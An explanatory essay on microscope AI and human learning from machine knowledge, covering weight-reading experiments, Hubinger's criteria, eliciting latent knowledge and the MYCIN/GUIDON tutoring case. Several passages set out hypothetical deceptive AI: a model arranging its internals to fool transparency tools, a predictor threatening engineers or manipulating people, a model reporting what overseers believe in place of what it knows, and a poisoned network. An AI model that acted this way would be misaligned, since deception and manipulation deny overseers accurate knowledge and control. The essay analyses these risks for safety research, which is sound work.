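# Can machine knowledge be transferred to humans without deploying the machine?

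## What counts as transferring knowledge from a machine to a person

Transferring knowledge from a machine to a person means teaching the person some of the machine's skill, so that they perform better without its help. Some computer programs outperform every person at particular tasks, most famously chess and Go, but now also in parts of biology and mathematics. The people who built the strongest of these programs did not write that skill into them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

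Much of the interest in this comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Some alignment researchers have proposed microscope AI, which means training a powerful model to make predictions and studying its insides to learn what it has picked up about the world, without ever deploying it. Deploying a model means letting its answers or actions affect the world. If microscope AI worked, people would gain the model's knowledge without the risks of deploying a powerful system. It works only to the extent that the knowledge can be put into a form a person can learn, and chess players, doctors and mathematicians have produced a fair amount of evidence on how far that is possible.

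### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It turns numbers that represent the squares of a game board, the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence into numbers that represent a move, a label or a guess at the next word. Each unit in between multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule (often replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer of units. With inputs 1, 0 and 1 and weights 0.5, 2 and −0.3, the total is 0.5 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.2.

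The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output was from the right one (or, in a game, how well the network scored), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have done better. It repeats this with more examples, often many millions of times. Nobody picks the values or knows, when training ends, what most of them are for.

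The weights stay fixed after training. The activations, which are the numbers the units compute from an input, differ from one input to the next. Weights and activations together make up the network's internals. A small game-playing network may have about 17,000 weights. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes a language model with 0.8 billion weights, which is still small by current standards. The model carries each token (a word or a piece of one) through the network as a list of 1,024 numbers, and every layer adds something to those numbers.

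A person can have all these numbers on file without understanding them. A single unit often responds strongly to several things that look unrelated to a person. Barez and colleagues also allow for a deeper obstacle: a network may use concepts (reusable pieces of information) that people have no natural way to describe. Researchers have hardly begun to look for such concepts.

### Reading, running, asking and deploying

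Somebody who wants to learn from a trained network can read its weights, run it in a closed laboratory, ask it questions, or let it act.

Reading weights means inspecting a network's stored numbers without running the network. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) calls this weight-based interpretability, as opposed to activation-based interpretability, which studies how a model responds to inputs. Weight reading drew a burst of attention in November 2026, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network played by looking at its 17,253 weights, with no tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got the same result and then tried networks they had trained on new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine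 holes and the player walks to a mole and hits it. Astra's answers placed the nine holes in a three-by-three grid every time, but they described a player who collects moles by stepping on them. A simple heatmap of the first layer's weights shows the same layout, so a person looking at one could have got about as far.

Results were weaker for larger networks. When Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million weights each, one of which they had poisoned throughout its training, it picked the poisoned one in all ten runs but never worked out what the poison did. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the weights of small image classifiers. The local arithmetic in its answers was sound, but the names it assigned were often wrong. In a network for satellite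 photographs, for example, it gave the name "frog" to an output supported by a feature that responds mostly to trees. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model specifically for the task, and it could simulate unfamiliar networks with 99% accuracy, though ordinary code did part of the arithmetic and the networks had only about 2,000 weights. In all of these experiments, a second, much larger model read the weights, so a person who wanted the knowledge would have had to run and trust that model.

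Running a model in a closed laboratory means feeding it chosen inputs and recording its activations, often while changing some of them to see how the output changes. The output goes only into a file. Almost all interpretability research, the effort to explain what networks have learned and why they behave as they do, works this way. Ahmed notes that methods for reverse-engineering a network need activations from forward passes (single runs of the calculation from input to output), access to internal states, or both. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, likewise say that most methods need direct access to weights and activations.

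So "without deploying" must still allow researchers to run the model, because nearly every tool that microscope AI depends on requires it. Without running it, they could only read its weights, which has so far given partial answers about small networks. Laboratory work is also limited. Kabra and colleagues point out that activation methods describe what a network computes on particular inputs, so they cannot reveal a hidden ability unless someone knows which inputs to try.

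People can also learn from a language model by asking it questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for having models teach people their concepts in conversation. The explanation then comes from the model rather than from a researcher studying its activations, and it may not match the model's internal computation. An answer also affects the world once somebody acts on it, so questioning a model comes close to deploying it, and microscope AI excludes it.

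A model is clearly deployed when it acts, for example by playing games against strangers online, sending email or making purchases. People can also learn from a model by watching it act.

### Statements, examples and practice

Explicit knowledge has been written down well enough for a stranger to use it from the text alone, like a recipe or a formula. Tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, shows in what someone can do, but they have not stated it and perhaps cannot. Most people who ride a bicycle can't say how they keep it upright. Loosely speaking, a newly trained network's knowledge is all tacit, since it shows only in how the network performs.

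Knowledge can reach a learner in three ways: through statements, chosen examples, and practice with feedback. Statements (rules, formulas, theorems) are the most portable. They can go into a book, other people can check them, and somebody can learn them without the machine present.

Teaching with chosen examples requires more of the learner. A teacher might pick a dozen chess positions that all illustrate one idea, show the machine's move in each, and leave the learner to work out what the positions have in common. Nobody has to put the idea into words, which makes it hard to check what the learner learned.

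In practice with feedback, the learner makes repeated attempts and the machine marks each one. This requires the machine, or a large store of its judgments, for as long as the lessons last. Real teaching usually mixes methods, but for microscope AI it matters which method transfers the knowledge, because people can examine a statement before they rely on it, unlike a trained intuition.

### Fidelity and share of the gap closed

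Fidelity measures how closely a written account or simplified copy reproduces the machine. For a machine that sorts things into classes, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity as the share of cases in which the copy and the original give the same prediction. For a machine that outputs numbers, fidelity is measured by how far the copy's numbers are from the original's.

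Goworek and colleagues give an example at the very top of the scale. Astra had written, weight by weight, a network that plays Breakout, the game in which a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. Two language models then translated the weights into ordinary programs without running the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The strategy is short enough to say aloud. The programs track which way the ball is moving, predict the column where it will land, and move the paddle there. However, Astra had built this network from a plan, and a trained network may not contain one to find.

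Share of the gap closed, G for short, measures whether a person improved:

G = (after − before) / (machine − before)

"Before" and "after" are the learner's scores before and after the lesson, and "machine" is the machine's score on the same kind of test. Suppose a learner scores 40, studies an account of what the machine does, and then scores 55, while the machine scores 90. The learner gained 15 points out of a gap of 50, so G = 30%. A value of zero means the lesson had no effect, 100% means the learner matched the machine, and a negative value means the lesson made the learner worse. The formula also works for scores where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

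G is not a standard measure in the literature. It serves here as a common yardstick for cases that otherwise have little in common.

G alone can overstate how much the lesson taught. People often get better at a test just by practising, so the experiment needs a control group that sits both tests but skips the lesson. If the controls in the invented example went from 40 to 50, the lesson accounts for only 5 of the 15 points, and the share due to it drops to 10%. The second test also has to use new items, because the learner may remember the answers to the old ones. The learner has to sit it without the machine, since otherwise the test would measure how well people follow advice.

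A complete list of a chess network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of the network, but it would not teach a person chess. With enough paper and time, someone could use the list to reproduce every move and still learn almost nothing about the game. Orgad and colleagues call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness" and want it tested on human subjects, because earlier work suggests that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. *Explainable AI* (2026) similarly calls for explanations that people in a given field can use and that are faithful to the model.

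A readable account of a machine can also fail to transfer its knowledge. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's predictions. The formula matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Against the actual costs, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data. A person who learned the formula copied from the network would therefore have predicted costs less accurately than someone using the formula fitted to the data. In Eshbaugh's reading, the network's advantage lay in the part of its behaviour that the copy missed. This is one network on one dataset, but the worry applies to any machine whose advantage over people lies in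 a small part of its behaviour.

A rule can also help people even if it describes the machine's strategy poorly. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), people managed a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to workers of different skill, and tried to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and perfect play then takes 34 steps. An algorithm compared records of human games with the optimal strategy and picked the single rule that should help most, "Server should cook twice". This rule leaves out nearly every decision in the optimal strategy. But in a randomised experiment, players who saw it averaged 37.1 steps in the final round, and 19% of them played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. The control group also improved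 with practice, but took four rounds to reach the level that players with the tip reached in the first.

Another group was told "Sous-chef should plate twice", a tip from a procedure that only tried to match the optimal strategy's most frequent actions. These players did worse than players with no tip at all, because plating comes at the end, when there is little left to gain, and the bottleneck was cooking. Fidelity measures how closely an account matches the machine, without considering the learner. The good tip worked because it corrected a habit these particular players had learned, keeping the slow server away from the cooking, which had been right while the chef was still there. That habit also made the tip harder to accept. More players followed the tip that earlier players had voted for, "Server should cook once", even though it was wrong.

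## The microscope AI proposal

Microscope AI started with Chris Olah, who in 2019 led OpenAI's Clarity team, a group that studied how image-recognition networks work inside. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, wrote the idea up after long conversations with Olah, and warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs rather than a statement of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

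Olah thought that understanding networks could make AI safer in four ways. He ranked microscopes last, below checking a system for faults before release, designing systems deliberately instead of by trial and error, and giving a system feedback on how it reached an answer. Those three can all help people build agents, which are systems that take actions in the world to reach a goal. Olah proposed microscopes as an alternative to agents. He objected that the safety community talked about avoiding a race but seemed to have accepted that somebody has to build agents.

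His example was Google Translate. Someone who types in a Finnish sentence gets an English one back and learns very little about Finnish. But the network must have learned a great deal about both languages to translate between them. A microscope would be an interface to that knowledge, so a linguist could study it without asking for any translations. Olah had made a similar comparison in an earlier essay on visualising networks, writing that a person with a telescope learns something about the telescope, but the remarkable part is what they learn about the stars.

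Hubinger's 2019 post left open whether a person or an automated system would act on the findings. With an automated system, nobody would have to understand the findings, so the problem of transferring knowledge to people arises only when a person acts on them. Hubinger went on to develop that version.

### Hubinger's two steps and four tests

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a procedure:

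1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use transparency tools (interpretability methods) to verify that the model isn't performing any optimisation.
2. Use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and let that guide human decisions.

Optimisation means searching through possible actions or plans for the one that best serves some goal, as a chess program does when it compares moves. Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by the same four criteria, two about safety and two about whether anyone would use the result.

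A training objective is *outer aligned* if people would like a model that was really trying to achieve it. Microscope AI's objective is accurate prediction, and Hubinger expected it not to be outer aligned because of an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about an idealised perfect predictor. Such a predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some of those programs might contain agents that predict well to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions. No real computer could run this predictor, and Hubinger left open whether anything similar would happen in practice.

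*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training will produce a model that pursues the chosen objective rather than some other goal that might have scored just as well. Microscope AI is meant to avoid this question by producing a model that pursues no goal, so the first step includes a check for optimisation. The proposal therefore depends on whether people can distinguish prediction from optimisation.

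*Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. Hubinger took OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, as a sign that powerful predictors would be affordable. That was a good guess, since large language models still begin their training by predicting text. He couldn't say what resources it would take to extract what the predictors had learned.

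*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished product could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger called this perhaps the biggest question mark. A microscope can't control a robot's fingers, and it is no use for small decisions that are too numerous to pay people to make. It might be enough for a few important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher, where having a person in the loop costs relatively little. People might also use the knowledge to build other systems safely.

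Olah was more pessimistic about this last test. He mostly agreed with the essayist Gwern, who had argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that agents will outcompete systems that only supply information. According to Hubinger's 2019 post, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly counting on his other three routes. He still hoped that the machine learning community would come to value understanding its models over beating benchmarks, or that the largest group of AI developers would get far enough ahead to stay with microscopes for a while, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents. In the second case, microscope AI wouldn't have to be competitive, but people would have to learn enough from it to justify the delay.

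### Why a model that never acts might be safe

*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) explains why a pure predictor might be safe even if it knew a great deal. In self-supervised learning, a program hides part of the data and trains the model to fill it in. The predictions serve only to build the model's representation of the world, and training never rewards the model for their effects. Reinforcement learning does reward results, so it favours whatever outputs produce them. A model that doesn't represent how its outputs affect people has no reason to manipulate them.

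The argument relies on the fact that each correction to the weights only makes the model likelier to guess one hidden word correctly. Suppose a model happened to learn to threaten its engineers so that they would give it easier data, such as files full of zeros. The threat wouldn't help it guess the current word. It couldn't make later words easier either, because Byrnes requires the engineers to choose all the data, and its order, before training starts. Further training would be as likely to erase the habit as to strengthen it. Byrnes had in mind a system that answers questions, but the reasoning fits microscope AI even better, since nobody uses its answers.

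He soon became less confident. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes argued that such a learner can still end up manipulating people if its predictions can influence the data it receives later. He also added a note to the original post saying that he is no longer excited about the approach. Microscope AI can be trained on fixed data, so this problem mostly applies after training, when people start to run the model and respond to what they find.

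A more basic objection is that a good model of the world may have to contain optimisation, because predicting people who choose their actions carefully means working out what they would choose. A model that predicts games between strong chess players, for example, has to find strong moves. Hubinger thought it quite likely that any world model able to answer questions such as "what is the best action for agent A in state x" must implicitly run some optimisation algorithm. If so, his check would reject nearly every model worth studying, unless developers blocked such questions or found a safe way to answer them.

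In the discussion under *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes accepted the premise, expecting search to be an essential part of future self-supervised systems, but denied that it mattered much. He pointed out that a program looking for a word in a document is also searching, and nobody fears it. That seems right, but it makes the check harder, because a tool that detects search inside a network also has to show what the search is for and whether the model could ever use it against the people studying the model.

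Another objection is that a model might plant something harmful in what people read from it. Keeping the computer off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the researchers themselves carry the content out. If a model had its own goals and had worked out that people would study it, it might arrange its internals so that a dangerous experiment looked safe. Byrnes's account of training gives some reason to doubt that a model would acquire such goals. Developers could also keep the model ignorant about people so that it couldn't tailor a deception to them, but then people couldn't learn much from it about medicine or economics.

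That leaves the transparency tools, which would have to work even on a model built to fool them. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rated the field on Hubinger's eight-level scale for such tools. Only levels seven and eight offer some defence against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two. Repeated checking is also risky, because a team that throws away each model that fails and trains another may eventually get one whose optimisation the tools can't detect. Olah and his coauthors had warned of a similar risk when feedback on a model's internals becomes part of its training.

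*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that a network could hide deceptive behaviour so well that no method could find it, as a good cipher hides a message. But the fact that ordinary training can find a network suggests that the network isn't built like a cipher. Detection therefore looks possible in principle, though nobody yet has a method that guarantees it.

### Olah's curve

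Olah was unusual in believing that people could understand large networks almost completely. He compared the work to decompiling software, or turning a program's machine code back into code that a person can read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it.

He also drew a graph, described in Hubinger's 2019 post, of how easy models are to interpret as they grow stronger. Very simple models, such as linear formulas, are easy to interpret because anyone can look at the weights. Somewhat stronger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled ones. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper, and interpretability rises until about human level. After that he expected it to fall again, because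 the models would use concepts that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

Olah had some evidence for the rising part. He found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. The falling part was a conjecture. *The Legibility Problem*, an essay from Asimov Press, illustrates what it might look like with top chess engines, which often play in a way "too far past the human frontier" to understand fully, but which people trust because they win. The essay warns that people could come to trust AI-made science in the same way, without fully understanding it. Even the rising part is open to doubt for language models, and in 2026 researchers were still arguing about whether people can make sense of these models' individual neurons.

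A microscope is most useful on a model that knows things people don't, but if the curve is right, such models will be the hardest to read. Some may be easier to read, though, because a network can be far below human level in general and still have learned something from a million images that no person has had time to look for. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls only because an unaided person is doing the reading, and that an "amplified" overseer, a person with AI assistants, might keep it level or even rising.

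### What became of the idea

Segerie's 2023 critique briefly discussed microscope AI, defining it broadly enough to let researchers run the model halfway and inspect its activations, as long as it never produced an output. He thought the idea went against almost every economic incentive and doubted that it would teach anybody much. He pointed out that Go players learn from the moves Go programs play, not from the programs' weights. He also did not expect anyone to learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, by reverse-engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao.

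Segerie also asked where new knowledge inside a model could have come from. If it was already on the internet, people can look it up. If nobody had written it down, finding it may require experiments or exploration, which is work for an agent. The remaining possibility is a deep pattern in the data that nobody has noticed but a model can absorb just by learning to predict. Segerie thought a model capable of this would probably have to surpass Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician famous for results that seemed to come from nowhere, and might be too dangerous to build. He called the reasoning fuzzy and said he was quite uncertain about the whole question.

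The last step looks too strong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists several cases in which people learned something from a network of modest general ability. One group trained a network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, and used it to show how facial features affect the judgments. Another group found previously unknown features in the shape of immune cells that help predict which proteins the cells make. These networks found patterns because they had the right data, not because they had a talent like Ramanujan's. Segerie also cited a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, that found only concepts people already knew. Later researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

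*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also shows how the meaning of "microscope AI" has shifted. Sharkey and colleagues use the term for using interpretability to discover knowledge, with no rule against deploying the model. One of their examples uses a language model to turn psychology articles into a map of causes and effects, so it depends on the model's output, which Olah's version was meant to avoid. They also note that most scientists can't use such methods. The methods require skill in machine learning and interpretability, plus enough knowledge of the subject to recognise when a pattern is new and important. Few people in any field have all three.

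Olah moved to Anthropic, where his team built what TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* calls a new microscope for looking inside language models. Its stated purpose is to help companies make AI systems follow human rules. This is closer to checking for faults, which Olah ranked first in 2019, than to learning about the world.

Segerie's critique drew many replies. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, answered that the uses of a scientific breakthrough are very hard to imagine before it happens. Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of new methods for splitting a network's activations into separate features. A less hopeful commenter pointed out that when researchers replace part of a network with their explanation of it, the result typically performs worse than a much smaller network, even though they have picked the easiest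 parts to explain. This point matters more for microscope AI than the other replies, because a person who learned only the explanation would miss most of what made the large network worth studying.

### Letting a model do the explaining

Even a perfect account of a network would be hard to read in full. The Linux kernel, which Olah uses as a comparison, has about 40 million lines of code. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need almost four years to read it without pausing to think. Reading selectively would help, since a person with one decision to make needs only a small part of the knowledge in a model, but someone would first have to find that part.

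One answer is to have a model do the explaining. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a good teaching model as one that would keep track of what the learner knows and misunderstands, offer explanations without being asked, and set tasks slightly beyond what the learner can manage alone. It could also learn a new word for a concept that people have no name for. In their example, a chess model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles around it and answers the player's questions. Researchers would test whether the player has learned the concept by asking whether it applies to new positions, or by checking whether the player's rating improves.

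Kim and colleagues illustrate the proposal with hypothetical examples but report no experiment. They acknowledge that it relies on the model being cooperative and that a conversation may miss important behaviour, so they recommend other methods for high-stakes checks on models that might be deceptive. They also acknowledge that models, like people, often lack access to the causes of their own behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the more hopeful hypothesis that a model may have access to information about itself that outsiders would struggle to recover. The same model could have such access for some kinds of question and lack it for others.

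Developers can also easily train a model to answer cooperatively without getting it to answer honestly. Suppose a model has learned from hospital records that a common drug damages the kidneys, while doctors believe the drug is safe. If developers train the model on medical questions and grade its answers by what doctors believe, "safe" gets full marks. A model that always says what a doctor would say therefore does at least as well in training as one that reports what it has learned, and the developers can't tell which one they have. Alignment researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*.

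Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a way round this that Christiano had proposed. Instead of asking a model for answers, developers search for a set of instructions, z, that lets people find the answers themselves. Each candidate gets a score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person following them assigns to yᵢ, the correct answer to example xᵢ. The sum runs over all the examples with known answers. People can't rate millions of candidates, so developers train models to imitate their ratings.

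In Barnes's example, people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs, and every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is any picture with white pixels in the bottom half" fit those photographs equally well, so the second term of the score is the same for both. An ordinary network might learn either rule. But people find the first far more plausible, and if they think it a thousand times more likely, it scores higher by log 1000, so it is chosen. They can then use it to recognise a husky on grass.

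The hard part is writing z. Barnes doubts that certain kinds of knowledge can be put into words at a reasonable length, and a text containing everything an image network has learned would be enormous. An alternative is to make z a network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person with such a network could classify dogs by checking whether the units for ears, tail and fluffy coat were active, without working through the pixels. However, the notes have to be true, and a note saying "husky" on a unit that detects snow would fit the labelled photographs just as well as a correct one. Barnes hopes that people would catch such errors by noticing, for instance, that the "husky" unit does not respond to ears or fur.

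Barnes sees imitative generalisation as converging with microscope AI. Both work only if there is a version of a network's knowledge that people can understand. Microscope AI trains the network first and then tries to extract that version, whereas imitative generalisation searches for it directly.

### Whether explanation brings deployment back

A model that teaches people counts as deployed, because lessons are meant to change what people believe and do. The deployment is limited, since the model has no tools and no bank account. But Byrnes's reason for thinking the model safe no longer applies. He thought it safe because it doesn't represent the effects of its outputs on people, and a good teacher has to represent them. A model that is better at predicting how a learner will take an explanation is also better able to mislead them.

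To guard against deception, Kim and colleagues suggest a method they compare to brain surgery on an awake patient. Researchers would question a model while changing its internals, and look for places where its explanations don't match what the changes reveal. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it didn't control. This might well make deception harder, but no one has tried the method on a model that is good at lying.

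Another possibility is to have a separate AI study the powerful model, and to deploy only the separate one. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system of this sort, which uses a library of 32 methods for analysing networks to investigate how other models store and use knowledge. This approach helps if the AI doing the studying is weaker or better understood than the model it studies, but the two often aren't independent. Barez and colleagues note that many such AIs start out as copies of the model they are supposed to explain. One commenter on Segerie's post feared that people would need a chain of AIs, each interpreting the previous one's interpretation.

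Imitative generalisation has the same problem. In the full scheme, developers finally train a model to give the answers people reached with the help of z, then use that model. They could stop earlier and keep only z, which would be much closer to microscope AI. But if z is very long, Barnes says, people will need an aligned model to pick out the parts that matter, and an aligned model is what most of these proposals are meant to produce.

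A written explanation that people can check for themselves avoids much of this, because they don't have to trust whoever wrote it. So the original safety argument holds best for knowledge that people can read unaided, and partly for knowledge they can verify once a model has written it down. Both cases depend on people being able to learn and use what they read in a model, which Olah and Hubinger could only assume. Barnes mentions one encouraging sign from Olah's team, which had built the OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of images showing what the units in several vision networks respond to. Team members learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from playing with it, though nobody seems to have tested how much they learned. Testing the premise doesn't require a superhuman model, and people had been trying to turn the knowledge in a program into lessons for human students since the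 1970s.

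## MYCIN and the expert systems: rules that worked in a program and failed as lessons

An expert system is a program that solves problems in one field by applying rules that people wrote by hand. In the 1970s and 1980s many researchers and companies thought such programs were the way to practical AI. An expert system should be much easier to learn from than a neural network, because its knowledge came from people and anyone can read its rules. If students can't learn a skill from those rules, then turning a network's weights into a similar list probably won't teach them much either.

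A group at Stanford University ran into this problem with MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe began in the early 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. MYCIN first covered bacterial infections of the blood, and the group later added meningitis. Meningitis can kill quickly, so doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism causing it. Until then, they rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the patient's age or recent surgery.

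### Writing and running the rules

The group built MYCIN by knowledge engineering, which means interviewing experts and writing down what they know in a form a program can apply. An engineer asked a doctor how to handle a certain kind of patient, drafted a rule from the answer, and ran the program on a case. If the doctor disagreed with the program's advice, they found the rule responsible and corrected it, or added a missing one. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 as a graduate student. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) reports that four years of work with physicians had produced about 450 rules, plus several hundred facts stored in tables.

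Rule 543, which Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, uses as a running example, has four conditions:

1. The patient has meningitis.
2. The evidence about the organism is only circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, the rule concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

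The numbers are certainty factors. They run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) and show how strongly the rule's author thought the conclusion followed. They aren't pure probabilities, because they also reflect how important it is to consider an organism when choosing a treatment. When two rules with positive factors a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them with this formula:

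combined = a + b × (1 − a)

Rule 535, which applies to alcoholics, gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.2. For an alcoholic who is also taking steroids, the two rules together give 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. Each new piece of supporting evidence adds its factor multiplied by the difference between the current total and 1, which represents certainty.

MYCIN applied its rules by chaining backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It found the rules that could settle the goal, then treated each of their conditions as a new goal. In one consultation that Clancey reproduces, MYCIN had established the first three conditions of Rule 543 and still had to determine whether the patient was taking steroids. Under Rule 395, a patient whose immune system isn't suppressed isn't taking steroids. Under Rule 343, a patient who isn't a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against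 infection) doesn't have a suppressed immune system. So MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the patient was a compromised host.

The doctor could type WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question. In Clancey's example the doctor did this three times, and each time MYCIN printed the next rule in the chain, ending with Rule 543. The doctor then answered no, which let MYCIN rule out steroids and drop Rule 543. These explanations were perfectly faithful, since MYCIN printed the same rules it was running.

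### A blind test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. All eight could take as long as they liked and consult any book. Including the treatment the hospital had actually given, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

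Eight outside experts, who had all published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They didn't know who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a program. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
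|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It got 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best specialist got 50. The experts who gave the ratings also disagreed with one another, which lowered everyone's scores. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Still, the result is good evidence that a few hundred written rules can match specialists on a narrow task.

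MYCIN scored 35 percentage points higher than the student, so the student had plenty to learn from it. A course based on MYCIN's rules might have closed part of that gap.

### GUIDON, the tutor built on MYCIN

The Stanford group expected such a course to be fairly easy to build. They thought MYCIN's rules and tables would be sufficient material and that only knowledge of how to teach was missing, as they explain in *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter in a collection of papers on MYCIN. Shortliffe had predicted in 1974 that medical students would make up a large share of MYCIN's regular users.

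Clancey tried to supply the missing part with GUIDON, a program that was running by early 1979. GUIDON used MYCIN's rules unmodified and added 200 rules about conducting a lesson, such as how to respond to a student's guess (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979, *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis*).

In a GUIDON lesson the student played the consultant. The program gave a patient's age, sex, race and laboratory reports, and the student had to ask for any other relevant facts and suggest which organisms might be causing the infection. MYCIN had already solved the same case, so GUIDON could compare the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's. It also estimated which rules the student knew. For example, if a patient had burns and had caught the infection in hospital, both facts would suggest *Pseudomonas*, but the second would also suggest two other organisms.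 If the student named only *Pseudomonas*, GUIDON concluded that the student was thinking of the burns.

Clancey's test of whether a student had learned MYCIN's methods was also sensible. The student should ask for the relevant facts in new and difficult cases and draw the right conclusions.

The teaching rules worked reasonably well and even carried over to another subject. Clancey (1986) reports in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that he replaced the medical rules with those of SACON, a program that advised engineers on structural analysis. After about an hour of small changes, GUIDON was giving a lesson in engineering.

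The medical lessons went wrong because of MYCIN's rules. In a lesson that Clancey calls pivotal, a student suggested that a 34-year-old patient had *Neisseria meningitidis*, a common cause of bacterial meningitis. When GUIDON prompted for supporting facts, the student gave the patient's age. GUIDON rejected the age as evidence for *Neisseria*, even though MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55.

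The rule had other conditions, for example that the meningitis was bacterial, and MYCIN hadn't finished checking them. It had therefore reached no conclusion about *Neisseria*, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave. The student had suspected a likely cause from partial information, as doctors do, but MYCIN had no way to represent such a hunch.

### Order hidden inside the rules

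GUIDON couldn't recognise that the student's reason was good because nothing in the rule marked age as the evidence and the other conditions as background. Age has a different role in Rule 535. Its conditions, in order, are that the patient has meningitis, that the evidence is circumstantial, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The rule points mainly to *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, now called *Streptococcus pneumoniae*.

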